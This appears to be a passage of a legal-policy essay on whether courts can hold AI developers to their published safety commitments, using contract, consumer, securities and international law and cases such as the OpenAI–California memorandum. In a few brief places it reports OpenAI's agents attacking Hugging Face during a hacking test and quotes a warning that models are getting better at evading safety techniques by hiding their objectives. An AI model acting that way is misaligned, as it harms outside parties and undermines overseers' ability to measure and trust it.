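Amodei had written that the government should issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. In the complaint, the plaintiffs cite this sequence to argue that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. Asking for a waiver seems weak evidence of guilt, because a careful company would also ask about conversations that turned out to be lawful. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work probably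 helps the plaintiffs more, because it shows that the rivals were talking, but the plaintiffs would still have to show what the companies agreed to.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants in the antitrust class action and invoked arbitration, a private alternative to court. The plaintiffs opposed both moves on 27 October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). That ruling concerned which companies belong in the case and did not decide whether they had agreed to anything.

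All four defendants or their owners signed the accord eleven days after the plaintiffs sued. Legal 500 notes that the president's signature gives them no immunity. The complaint stresses that no agency compelled the companies to coordinate, and the companies could hardly argue that the accord did, since everyone involved calls it voluntary. A law requiring the same audits would help them more, because each company would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an understanding with its rivals.

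The lawsuit gives the companies a reason to describe all their pledges as separate. A company that tells the court it is responsible only for its own pledges will find it hard to object when a rival drops its auditors. If the company later wants to drop its own auditors, it can point out that it never claimed to need anyone's permission.

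## Can a court hold a company to a published commitment?

A developer that made its safety pledge alone can withdraw it without a rival's permission, but its customers may still sue. If a hospital chose company A's models because of A's sixty-day testing promise and A then stops the tests, the hospital can argue in court that A owes it the tests or that A misled it. The second argument has a better chance under American law, though winning on either would probably get the hospital money rather than the tests.

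### Is a promise on a website a contract?

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is what each side gives in exchange for what it gets. The parties must also appear to intend a legal obligation. Courts judge this by how a reasonable person would understand the words, so a party's private reservations don't count.

A company's public promise occasionally becomes a contract with anyone who meets its terms. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), an English court ordered a company to pay £100 to a woman who caught influenza despite using its product, a ball that gave off medicinal fumes. The company had advertised that reward to anyone who fell ill after using the ball three times a day for two weeks, and said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere. American law also recognises such contracts if a reasonable reader would take the promise as an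 offer. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a federal court rejected a man's claim to a fighter jet that a television advertisement had jokingly priced at seven million Pepsi points.

A's sentence is a serious promise of tests, but it doesn't require anyone to do anything in return, whereas Mrs Carlill had to use the smoke ball for two weeks. The hospital could argue that it paid for the tests when it paid for the models. But it presumably signed a written sales contract, and such contracts usually include a clause saying they are the whole agreement. If the sixty days aren't in that contract, the hospital's claim probably fails.

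Real pledges are also worded more cautiously than A's. Anthropic introduces its Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". A judge looking for an intention to be legally bound would probably count the word "voluntary" against the hospital.

A's own engineers may have a better claim than its customers, because they can say they gave A their work in return. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had a policy of finding new posts for managers whose jobs it abolished, and had said it would keep the policy unless a change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy after several months' notice. The Supreme Court of California assumed that no such change had happened and still ruled for the company. It held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length if the policy has run for a reasonable time, the employer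 gives reasonable notice, and employees keep any benefits they have already earned.

So even where a published policy has become part of a contract, a California court may let the company end the policy without anyone else's agreement. This favors the company much more than Gilbert's rule that everyone must concur. The engineers would have a complaint mainly if A stopped without telling them, or tried to take back something they had already earned, such as a bonus for finishing the tests.

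### Relying on a promise without a contract

Under promissory estoppel, someone who acted on a promise can sometimes recover even if they gave nothing in return for it. In California, the hospital must show that A made a clear promise, that the hospital relied on it, that its reliance was reasonable and foreseeable, and that it suffered a loss as a result. This rule is close to the strict view of promising on which a breach wrongs only people who relied on the promise and were harmed.

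Suppose the hospital spent $300,000 connecting A's models to its records and turned down a rival supplier because of the tests. Its own rules forbid it to use models that outsiders haven't tested, so it must now start again. The hospital has a decent claim, because the promise is clear and A wrote it to reassure buyers like the hospital. But judges can limit the remedy to what fairness requires, so the hospital might get its $300,000 back while A remained free to release untested models.

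A court would probably not treat a vaguer pledge as a promise. When General Motors sought tax reductions for its Willow Run plant in Michigan, the plant manager told officials that, given favourable demand, the investment would allow the plant to "maintain continuous employment". The company later decided to move the work to Texas. A trial judge ordered it to stay, but a Michigan appeals court reversed the order in *Charter Township of Ypsilanti v. General Motors* (1993). The appeals court thought that companies seeking tax breaks naturally talk up the jobs they will bring, and that the town should not have taken this as a promise.

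The township lost its case against General Motors even though it had given up tax revenue. Most of what AI developers say about safety is no firmer than the company's statements about jobs. The promise to stop in the Seoul commitments is firmer, but each company sets its own thresholds for stopping, so a judge would struggle to determine what a customer was entitled to expect.

A company can also make reliance less reasonable by warning that its policy may change. If A's website had added "we may revise this after ninety days' notice", the hospital could still complain if the tests stopped suddenly, but only about the tests it lost in the first ninety days.

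### Suing on somebody else's contract

If A hired a testing firm under a contract, the hospital might try to enforce that contract as a third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the parties meant to benefit. The California Supreme Court set a demanding test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The outsider must in fact benefit from the contract, the parties must have had a motivating purpose to benefit her, and letting her sue must fit their aims and reasonable expectations. The court held that an employee could not sue the payroll firm her employer had hired, even though the firm calculated her wages.

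The hospital would benefit from A's tests much as that employee benefited from accurate payroll. But A may have hired the testers mainly to protect itself, and most commercial contracts expressly bar outsiders from enforcing them. The hospital's claim is likely to fail unless the contract states that A's customers may sue.

An outsider has even less chance of enforcing a pledge to a government, because there is no contract to enforce. If a ministry signed a contract with A, courts would still usually presume that the public benefits only incidentally and so can't enforce it. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let a county sue drug makers that had allegedly overcharged its clinics, even though the companies had signed agreements with the federal government capping those prices. Congress had left enforcement to the government, and the Court didn't want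 private lawsuits to bypass that choice.

People harmed by a model may be able to sue whether or not the developer published a safety commitment. Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company, relies on a California computer-fraud law. Such a case can compensate victims, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a safety commitment followed before something goes wrong.

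### Misleading the customer

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that A meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer lost money.

Breaking a promise isn't automatically deceptive, because A may have meant the promise when it made it. But "outside testers have sixty days with every new model" also describes what A does now. If A ends that testing and leaves the sentence on its website, the description becomes false, whatever A intended when it wrote it.

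The commission has long treated privacy policies this way. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, promised not to share customers' details without their consent. It then rented the details to marketers and later rewrote its policy to allow this. In 2004 the commission charged that the company had deceived its customers, and that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

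The sum is tiny, but the case limits what a revised policy can do. By analogy, A could announce that next year's customers will get untested models, but it could not so easily apply the change to a hospital that had already paid for a year because of the tests. The analogy is imperfect because Gateway already held its customers' data, while A's tests concern models it hasn't yet released.

Only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce section 5. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can obtain an order and seek large penalties if the company breaks it. The commission must also be willing to act. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the commission.

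State consumer laws let customers sue for themselves. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a Californian accused Nike of using press releases and letters to newspapers and universities to lie about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's supreme court held that these statements could count as commercial speech, which is subject to false advertising laws, even though they weren't ordinary advertisements. Nike later settled for $1.5 million. A blog post about A's testing could be commercial speech for the same reason, since it tells potential customers facts about A's own business.

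Kasky hadn't lost anything, but California voters changed the law in 2004, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the deception. A subscriber can meet that test by showing that she would not have bought the model, or would have paid less, if she had known the truth. If a million subscribers each overpaid by $2 a month, A would owe them $24 million for a year of silence. Someone who never bought anything from A could not bring this claim, even if an untested model endangered him.

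The claim still needs a specific statement. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, tells readers "how we are meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments". A customer who found one unmet commitment would have trouble proving that sentence false, because Anthropic could reply that it was still working towards that one. A statement that a named model had passed a named test would be much easier to check. (California's SB 53 separately prohibits some false statements about catastrophic risk, but leaves the penalties to the state's attorney general.)

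### Misleading investors

Once a developer sells shares, investors can also sue under securities law over its statements about safety. Under the main federal anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, they must show that the company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or with extreme recklessness, that they relied on the statement when they traded, and that they lost money because of it. If the registration statement for a public offering contained a material falsehood, buyers in that offering generally don't need to prove that the company knew.

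Courts make an exception for puffery, which is optimism too vague for a sensible investor to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected claims over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which the company had promoted and its chief executive had broken. The judges called such codes "inherently aspirational". By contrast, after an explosion at a Massey Energy mine killed 29 people, a trial court in 2012 let investors sue the company over its statements about its safety record, including injury rates that the investors said were false.

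Anthropic's public filings and statements contain examples of both kinds. The founders' letter in the company's prospectus, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, calls Anthropic a "deeply values-driven organization". A court would almost certainly call that puffery, and would probably treat the company's belief that the market will reward safe AI the same way. Wang and Soni (2026) quote that belief from a draft of the prospectus in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. They also report Anthropic's statement that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Because that statement gives a specific figure, an investor could try to show that it was wrong.

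### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, contains many warnings that would help the company in such a lawsuit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic defines its purpose in the prospectus as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, then says, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". It gives "no assurance" that its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks will succeed. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also says in the prospectus that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

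*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", because they have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. A developer that promised investors reliable safety tests after giving that warning would be contradicting its own filing.

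These passages are mostly about the risk that safety measures might fail. They don't cover the risk that Anthropic might abandon its voluntary commitments, which is different because a company can keep every promise and still have an accident. The closest warning in the filing, according to Boston 25 News, is that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. That is roughly the situation in which its 2023 policy required it to pause. In the filing, Anthropic lists regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation among the possible results, so an investor could hardly claim to have been promised a pause.

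The prospectus also limits what Anthropic has committed to since Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will take the other steps Amodei proposed only if the whole industry does. If that reading is right, investors have fair notice that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

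A warning may not protect a company if the problem it describes has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing privacy failures as a possibility when, they alleged, it already knew of one. Similarly, A couldn't safely tell investors that it "may be unable to complete" its tests if it had stopped doing them in March.

Even a successful securities case is an odd way to enforce a safety pledge, because investors recover only if their shares fall when the truth comes out. If A secretly dropped its tests, and its share price rose on the news because new models would arrive two months sooner, the shareholders would have no loss and therefore no claim.

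### Why it matters whether A announces its withdrawal

Suppose A decides on 1 March to end its tests. It could announce that it won't test models released from 1 June onward, and update its website. Or it could stop testing immediately, say nothing, and leave the promise on its website.

| Claim | A gives three months' notice | A stops silently and leaves the promise up |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, if there is one | Probably fails, unless the contract fixes a longer period | Probably succeeds |
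| Promissory estoppel | At most covers what customers spent before 1 March | Also covers what they spend later, until they learn the truth |
| Deception | Fails, unless A never meant to keep the promise or applies the change to people who have already paid | Strong, because the website is now false |
| Securities | Fails if A's other statements match the notice | Possible, if the statement was specific and the shares fall when the truth comes out |

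A's announcement removes the falsehood on which the last two claims depend. After it, relying on the commitment is also unreasonable, because a hospital that signs up in April knows what it will get. But the announcement doesn't show that A was morally free to stop, just as Ruth's message on Thursday didn't free her from driving Daniel.

The law therefore encourages companies to retract commitments openly, which is good for customers, but it does little to discourage them from retracting. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 shows how well an open change protects a company. Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons, so outside analysts such as Williams and Freund could report that the commitment was gone. They also noted that Anthropic wasn't lowering any existing safeguards, so a customer who had bought a product because of those safeguards would struggle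 to show any loss.

Companies sometimes disclose a change without announcing it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to define each safety level in advance. The change appeared in a marked-up copy of its policy, linked from its list of versions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the third level's protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promised definition of the fourth level, ASL-4, was missing. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to later versions. Anthropic also said that it did define the dangerous capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had included detailed tests for early warning signs, and that these were still missing.

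A deception claim over the removed promise would probably fail. The policy in force when the model came out no longer contained it, and few customers choose a model because its developer has defined the next safety level. But the commission expects companies to disclose important facts where people will notice them, and a link to a marked-up PDF does not meet that standard. If Anthropic had removed something customers cared about, such as a limit on how it used their data, such a link might not have been enough.

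An announcement also helps the company because it usually starts the time limit for suing. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI failed because of this sort of time limit.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million through an intermediary, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He left its board in 2018, and in 2019 OpenAI publicly created a for-profit arm. Musk argued that he had given the money because of a commitment to develop AI as a charity for the public's benefit, and that creating the for-profit arm betrayed that commitment.

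He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, alleging breach of contract and promissory estoppel, among other claims. He withdrew that case in June and brought a broader one in federal court in August. The main claims to reach trial were that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, had helped them. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose.

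OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was no binding agreement to remain a nonprofit and that developing advanced AI needed far more money than a nonprofit could raise, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). OpenAI would need the second defence only if there was a binding agreement. Even then, the cost of computers would excuse OpenAI only if the founders hadn't foreseen it or had agreed to allow for it.

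The court did not have to choose between these positions. After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to find, on 18 May 2026, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. He knew, or should have known, about OpenAI's change of direction years before he sued.

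Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even if he persuades the judges that he sued in time, he will still have to argue his case about the commitment itself.

So the case doesn't show that a developer's founding commitments are unenforceable. Musk was unusually well placed to enforce one because he had given money for a stated purpose, had negotiated with the other founders, and could afford years of litigation. Someone who had only read on OpenAI's website that it worked for humanity's benefit would have had none of these advantages. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, are usually better placed to act for such people.

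The result also means that a person who is let down gradually risks suing either too early or too late. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have said that he was complaining too soon, because its nonprofit still controlled the for-profit arm. By 2024 it could say that he had waited too long. A developer that weakens its policy a little every year may leave its critics with the same problem, since no single change seems worth a lawsuit until the deadline for suing over the first one has passed.

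### France's promise to stop nuclear tests

International law is much more willing than American contract law to hold a speaker to a public declaration, but only if the speaker is a state. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part in the case, but in 1974 its president and ministers said publicly several times that the tests planned for that summer would be its last atmospheric ones.

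The court ruled in December 1974, in the *Nuclear Tests* cases, that these statements legally bound France. A state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to, even if it gets nothing in exchange and no other state accepts the declaration or replies to it. The court based this on good faith, since other states are entitled to trust such a declaration and to insist that the state honour it. The early twentieth-century philosopher Adolf Reinach held a similar view. As Salice and Massin explain, he thought that a promise creates a claim and an obligation simply by being a promise.

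France's wording was no firmer than much of what AI companies write. In June 1974 the French president's office had announced only that France "will be in a position to pass on to the stage of underground explosions". The court inferred an intention to be bound from the statements as a whole and the seniority of the people who made them. It added that France had not implicitly kept the power to change its mind arbitrarily.

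The ruling also suited France. Once the majority had found that France was bound to stop its tests, they said that Australia and New Zealand had what they wanted, so there was nothing left to decide. Six of the fifteen judges disagreed, and several of them pointed out that Australia had also asked for a ruling that the tests were unlawful. The court may have been readier to find a binding promise because that let it avoid deciding a difficult case.

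New Zealand returned to the court in 1995, when France announced a new series of underground tests. The court rejected its request because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. A state's public declaration can be binding but cover less than its audience hoped.

### When may a state take its declaration back?

In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, published ten guiding principles on such declarations. A declaration binds a state only if it is public, shows a will to be bound, and is in clear and specific terms. If the scope of the obligation is unclear, the principles call for a narrow reading. The state can address the declaration to one other state, several, or the whole international community.

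Under the tenth principle, a state can't revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. To judge whether a revocation is arbitrary, one should consider any terms about revocation in the declaration, how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed. So the state doesn't need anyone's consent to revoke, as it would under a joint commitment, but it can't revoke merely because it has changed its mind.

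This is a sensible standard for judging a company's withdrawal, although no court would use it for that. Under it, A could replace its sixty days of testing with a better test that takes an hour, if it first gave the hospital time to adjust. A could not drop the tests in the week they delayed a profitable model without giving another reason.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is harder to judge. The company published its reasons, so the decision wasn't a whim, but some people had relied on the pause. Much would depend on whether the political turn against regulation was a fundamental change or just a disappointing one.

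The legal rule itself doesn't apply to companies. The International Court of Justice decides disputes only between states, so Britain could not take a company there for breaking a commitment it made in Seoul. An American judge hearing a claim against A would apply state contract law, which normally requires consideration or reliance, and could not hold A to a declaration just because A meant it.

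Courts also have a good reason to treat companies differently from states. France had no practical way to sign a contract with every country that might be downwind of its tests, so it could hardly have reassured them unless its declarations were binding. A developer can sign an enforceable contract, so if it publishes a pledge instead, a court may reasonably conclude that it wanted to avoid a legal obligation.

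The international court has drawn a similar distinction for states. Mali's president told a journalist that his country would accept an African commission's ruling on its border with Burkina Faso, even if the line ran through Mali's capital. In the *Frontier Dispute* case (1986), the court held that his statement did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement to accept the ruling and had not. By that reasoning, a developer that addresses the whole public is more like France, because it has nobody to sign with. A developer that makes a pledge in a room with five rivals and a president could have signed an agreement with them, so it is more like Mali.

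## Which arrangements make a commitment hard to withdraw?

OpenAI has made one set of safety promises that it can't end just by publishing a new policy. In 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object. In October they agreed, after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions that included the safety promises.

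### A promise to two attorneys general

California and OpenAI both signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which sets out the state's conditions. The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so the company can't remove this power by raising the thresholds.

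The memorandum has no end date, and both sides must consent in writing to end it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a cut in the rights of the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

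Delaware set very similar conditions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Nobody could demand on the public's behalf that Company A keep its promise to the public, or agree to release the company from it. An official elected in one small state is an odd representative for people in Lagos or Jakarta, but probably better than none. A more practical worry is that a later attorney general of California could release OpenAI from the memorandum without asking the public.

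The notice period doesn't give the attorney general a veto. If the nonprofit gave notice on 1 March that it would give up control of the company, it could go ahead on 22 March unless he had persuaded a judge to stop it. The safety committee's power to halt releases isn't fully secure either. OpenAI agreed that the committee "has and will continue to have" that power, but in the next sentence it agreed to warn the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the promise to give warning allows changes that the first sentence seems to rule out.

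The nonprofit's directors may not want to use their powers, because most of them also sit on the company's board. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only the nonprofit, in addition to the safety committee's chair. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, since nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards. The criticism of the deal is fair, but OpenAI kept this promise, and anyone could check that it had.

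Most of the other commitments are harder to check. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It could confirm that OpenAI was keeping five and presumed it was keeping eight more. The committee's chair had testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee formally asked for two model releases to be delayed, but the contract that is supposed to give the committee its approval right isn't public.

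California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state's two claims are under its unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance. The attorney general had an enforceable agreement about safety, the memorandum, but based his claims on general law instead. One likely reason is that the memorandum mostly settles who decides about safety and sets no standard for a safe test, so a badly run test doesn't clearly breach it.

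The memorandum also promises the attorney general regular meetings and "timely information", but he may still not get the documents he wants. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had engaged constructively with the state. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

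### Clothing brands that agreed to arbitration

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. About 200 brands eventually joined. They committed for five years to pay for independent inspections, make their suppliers repair what inspectors found, and ensure the suppliers could afford the repairs.

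A dispute went first to a committee of brands and unions with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take it to binding arbitration. A 1958 treaty requires most countries' courts to enforce such awards, so staying out of Bangladesh wouldn't protect a brand that ignored one.

The unions used this procedure twice, bringing cases in 2016 against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The brands' names remained confidential. The unions alleged that the brands had not made suppliers fix hazards by the deadlines or helped make the repairs affordable. The brands objected that the unions hadn't met the conditions for going to arbitration, but in September 2017 the arbitrators let both cases proceed.

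Both brands then settled, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest for a union fund supporting workers. The repair money came to at most about $13,000 per factory, a small sum for a global brand. The arbitrators never decided whether either company had broken the accord, but the unions got money for repairs because the brands could not stop the cases.

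It helped that the accord's inspectors published their findings for each factory, so the unions could see who was late. The unions also had a better reason to complain than a rival brand would, because their members worked in the buildings.

A fixed term protects a commitment only until the term ends. When the five years ended in 2018, the brands and unions had to negotiate a new agreement, and they did so again in 2021 and 2023. Each time, a brand could leave by not signing the next one.

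### Banks that left one after another

Banks could leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance whenever they liked. The United Nations convened it in April 2021 with 43 banks, and at its peak it had more than 140. Members pledged to cut the greenhouse gas emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs left on 6 December, followed by Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America |
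| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase left by 7 January, and Canada's largest banks followed |
| March 2025 | Sumitomo Mitsui, Mitsubishi UFJ and other Japanese banks left |
| April 2025 | The remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's temperature goal |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS left |
| Late August 2025 | The alliance paused its work and asked members to vote on its future |
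| 3 October 2025 | The alliance announced that it was closing |

The six big American banks all left within 32 days, shortly after Donald Trump's re-election. Since 2022, Republican state attorneys general had been investigating them over their membership. Leaving reduced their legal and political risk, and nobody could penalize them for it.

Each departure probably also made the next one easier. Suppose six banks would gain 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 by leaving. The first to leave loses 10 from bad publicity, and this loss shrinks by 2 with each departure. The first bank leaves because 11 is more than 10, the second because 9 is more than 8, and so on until all six have gone. If the loss stayed at 10, only the first bank would leave. The real banks were also under the same political pressure at the same time, so some would surely have left whatever the others did.

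HSBC, Barclays and UBS left the alliance even after it loosened its rules in April 2025. Many of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets. But in February 2025, two months after leaving, Wells Fargo dropped its goal of reaching net zero in the emissions it financed. That goal was a unilateral commitment, and Wells Fargo no longer belonged to an alliance that could ask about the decision.

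### Promising profits before earning them

A company may accept stricter terms if it signs before it knows whether they will cost it anything. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers commit in advance to giving away a share of any extremely large profits. As an invented example, suppose a company must donate a fifth of its profits above 1 per cent of the world's yearly output. If world output is $100 trillion, the company owes nothing on its first $1 trillion of profit, and it owes $100 billion if it makes $1.5 trillion.

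Signing is cheap because almost no company that signs will ever have to pay, and it may earn a company goodwill from its staff, the public and governments. The money would otherwise belong to shareholders, but O'Keefe and colleagues concluded that a board can probably agree to this legally in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. They reasoned that courts there allow reasonable corporate giving and that the expected cost is small at the time of signing.

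"The Windfall Clause" proposes that AI developers commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The commitment is meant to be a legal obligation rather than a statement of principle, so it has to be a contract that someone is entitled to sue on. The report also considers the objection that companies would evade the clause. A developer could, for example, move its best model into a new company that never signed, so the contract would have to cover successors and subsidiaries. A harder problem is that a company with such large profits could afford to fight any lawsuit for decades.

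From 2019 OpenAI capped what its investors could earn, and profits above the cap would have gone to its nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit received a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the old caps or the new right for outsiders to tell which is worth more.

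Shares are harder to take back than a promise of future profits, because the nonprofit already owns them. But they also affect the nonprofit's motives. *Not For Private Gain* points out that a right that pays off only if the company grows tenfold by a deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed, even though its own committee is supposed to halt dangerous releases.

### What made leaving harder

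These arrangements differ in six ways that affect how easily a company can leave. The White House accord of 2026 is included for comparison.

| | OpenAI and California | Bangladesh Accord | Net-Zero Banking Alliance | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named counterparty | Attorney general | Unions | None with a claim to enforce | Unclear |
| Fixed term | No end date | Five years | None | None reported |
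| Notice | 21 days for four kinds of change | No early exit | None | None reported |
| Neutral judge | A state court | Arbitrators | None | None |
| Cost of leaving early | A lawsuit | An enforceable award | Bad publicity | Bad publicity |
| Public verification | Annual report, few details | Inspection results for each factory | Targets the banks published | Audit reports go to company boards |

The counterparty seems to matter most, because the other protections do little unless somebody wants to use them. The best counterparty is one that loses something when the company leaves. When some banks left, the remaining banks had little reason to pursue them, and several soon left too. A state government may have mixed motives. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped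 move California's budget from deficit to surplus. The state sued anyway, so a financial interest in a company's success doesn't always stop a government from acting.

The next arrangement is a neutral judge. Without one, the unions could only have complained publicly about the two brands. A judge also makes a notice period more than a warning, because the other side can use the time to bring its objection to the judge before the harm is done.

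The penalty for withdrawing has to be large enough to affect a company's decision, which is difficult when the company is very rich. California is asking for $2,500 from each OpenAI defendant for every violation it proves, though it also wants the company to give up profits from the conduct. A contract could set a much larger sum, but courts often refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment instead of an estimate of the loss. An order to run the skipped tests before releasing a model is probably a stronger deterrent than a fine, and it gives the people who relied on the promise what they wanted.

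Strict obligations can be easier for a company to accept if they have a fixed end date. Public verification lets the other party find out when it has grounds for a complaint. If the unions had seen only a brand's own statement that repairs were "progressing", they would have struggled to bring a case.

### The case against making it too hard

A company may refuse to join an agreement that it couldn't later leave. In May 2013, Gap said it was ready to sign the Bangladesh Accord if the brands changed how courts would handle disputes. They didn't, and that July, Gap, Walmart and other retailers, mostly North American, set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had no comparable contract with unions. By about the end of 2018, each scheme reported that its factories had completed roughly 90% of the required repairs.

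So the looser scheme wasn't clearly worse at getting buildings repaired. But both figures come from the schemes themselves, and the retailers in the Alliance may have worked harder because critics kept comparing them with the Accord. Far more brands joined the strict scheme than the loose one, so strict terms don't necessarily drive companies away, at least after a disaster.

Others will sign but ask for vaguer wording, since a company that expects a judge to read its promise has good reason to promise as little as possible. In the California memorandum, OpenAI's duties are precise about who appoints directors and when to give notice. Elsewhere it agreed only to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which it could hardly breach without stopping those measures altogether.

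A strict commitment may also turn out to be harmful. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. If a developer had promised to finish such a test on every new model by a fixed date, it would have had to either break its promise or continue a test that was hurting another company.

Terms that make a commitment hard for a developer to withdraw can also bind the other party. The Economic Security Project reported that a coalition had asked California's attorney general to revisit his memorandum with OpenAI before the company sells shares to the public. He can't end the memorandum without OpenAI's written consent, and presumably needs its consent to add new duties. But he reserved his other legal rights, so he could still sue OpenAI under his authority to supervise charities.

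### A model exit clause

A company can make its commitment hard to drop for a bad reason and still leave itself a way out for a good one. Suppose A makes its sixty-day testing promise in a contract with an association of hospitals that use its models. The hospitals agree to report any faults they find, so each side gives something in return, as contract law normally requires. The contract might include these terms:

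1. A will keep this commitment for three years.
2. A may end or weaken it sooner by giving the association ninety days' notice. A will publish the notice and its reasons the same day, and will keep the commitment in full for at least the ninety days.
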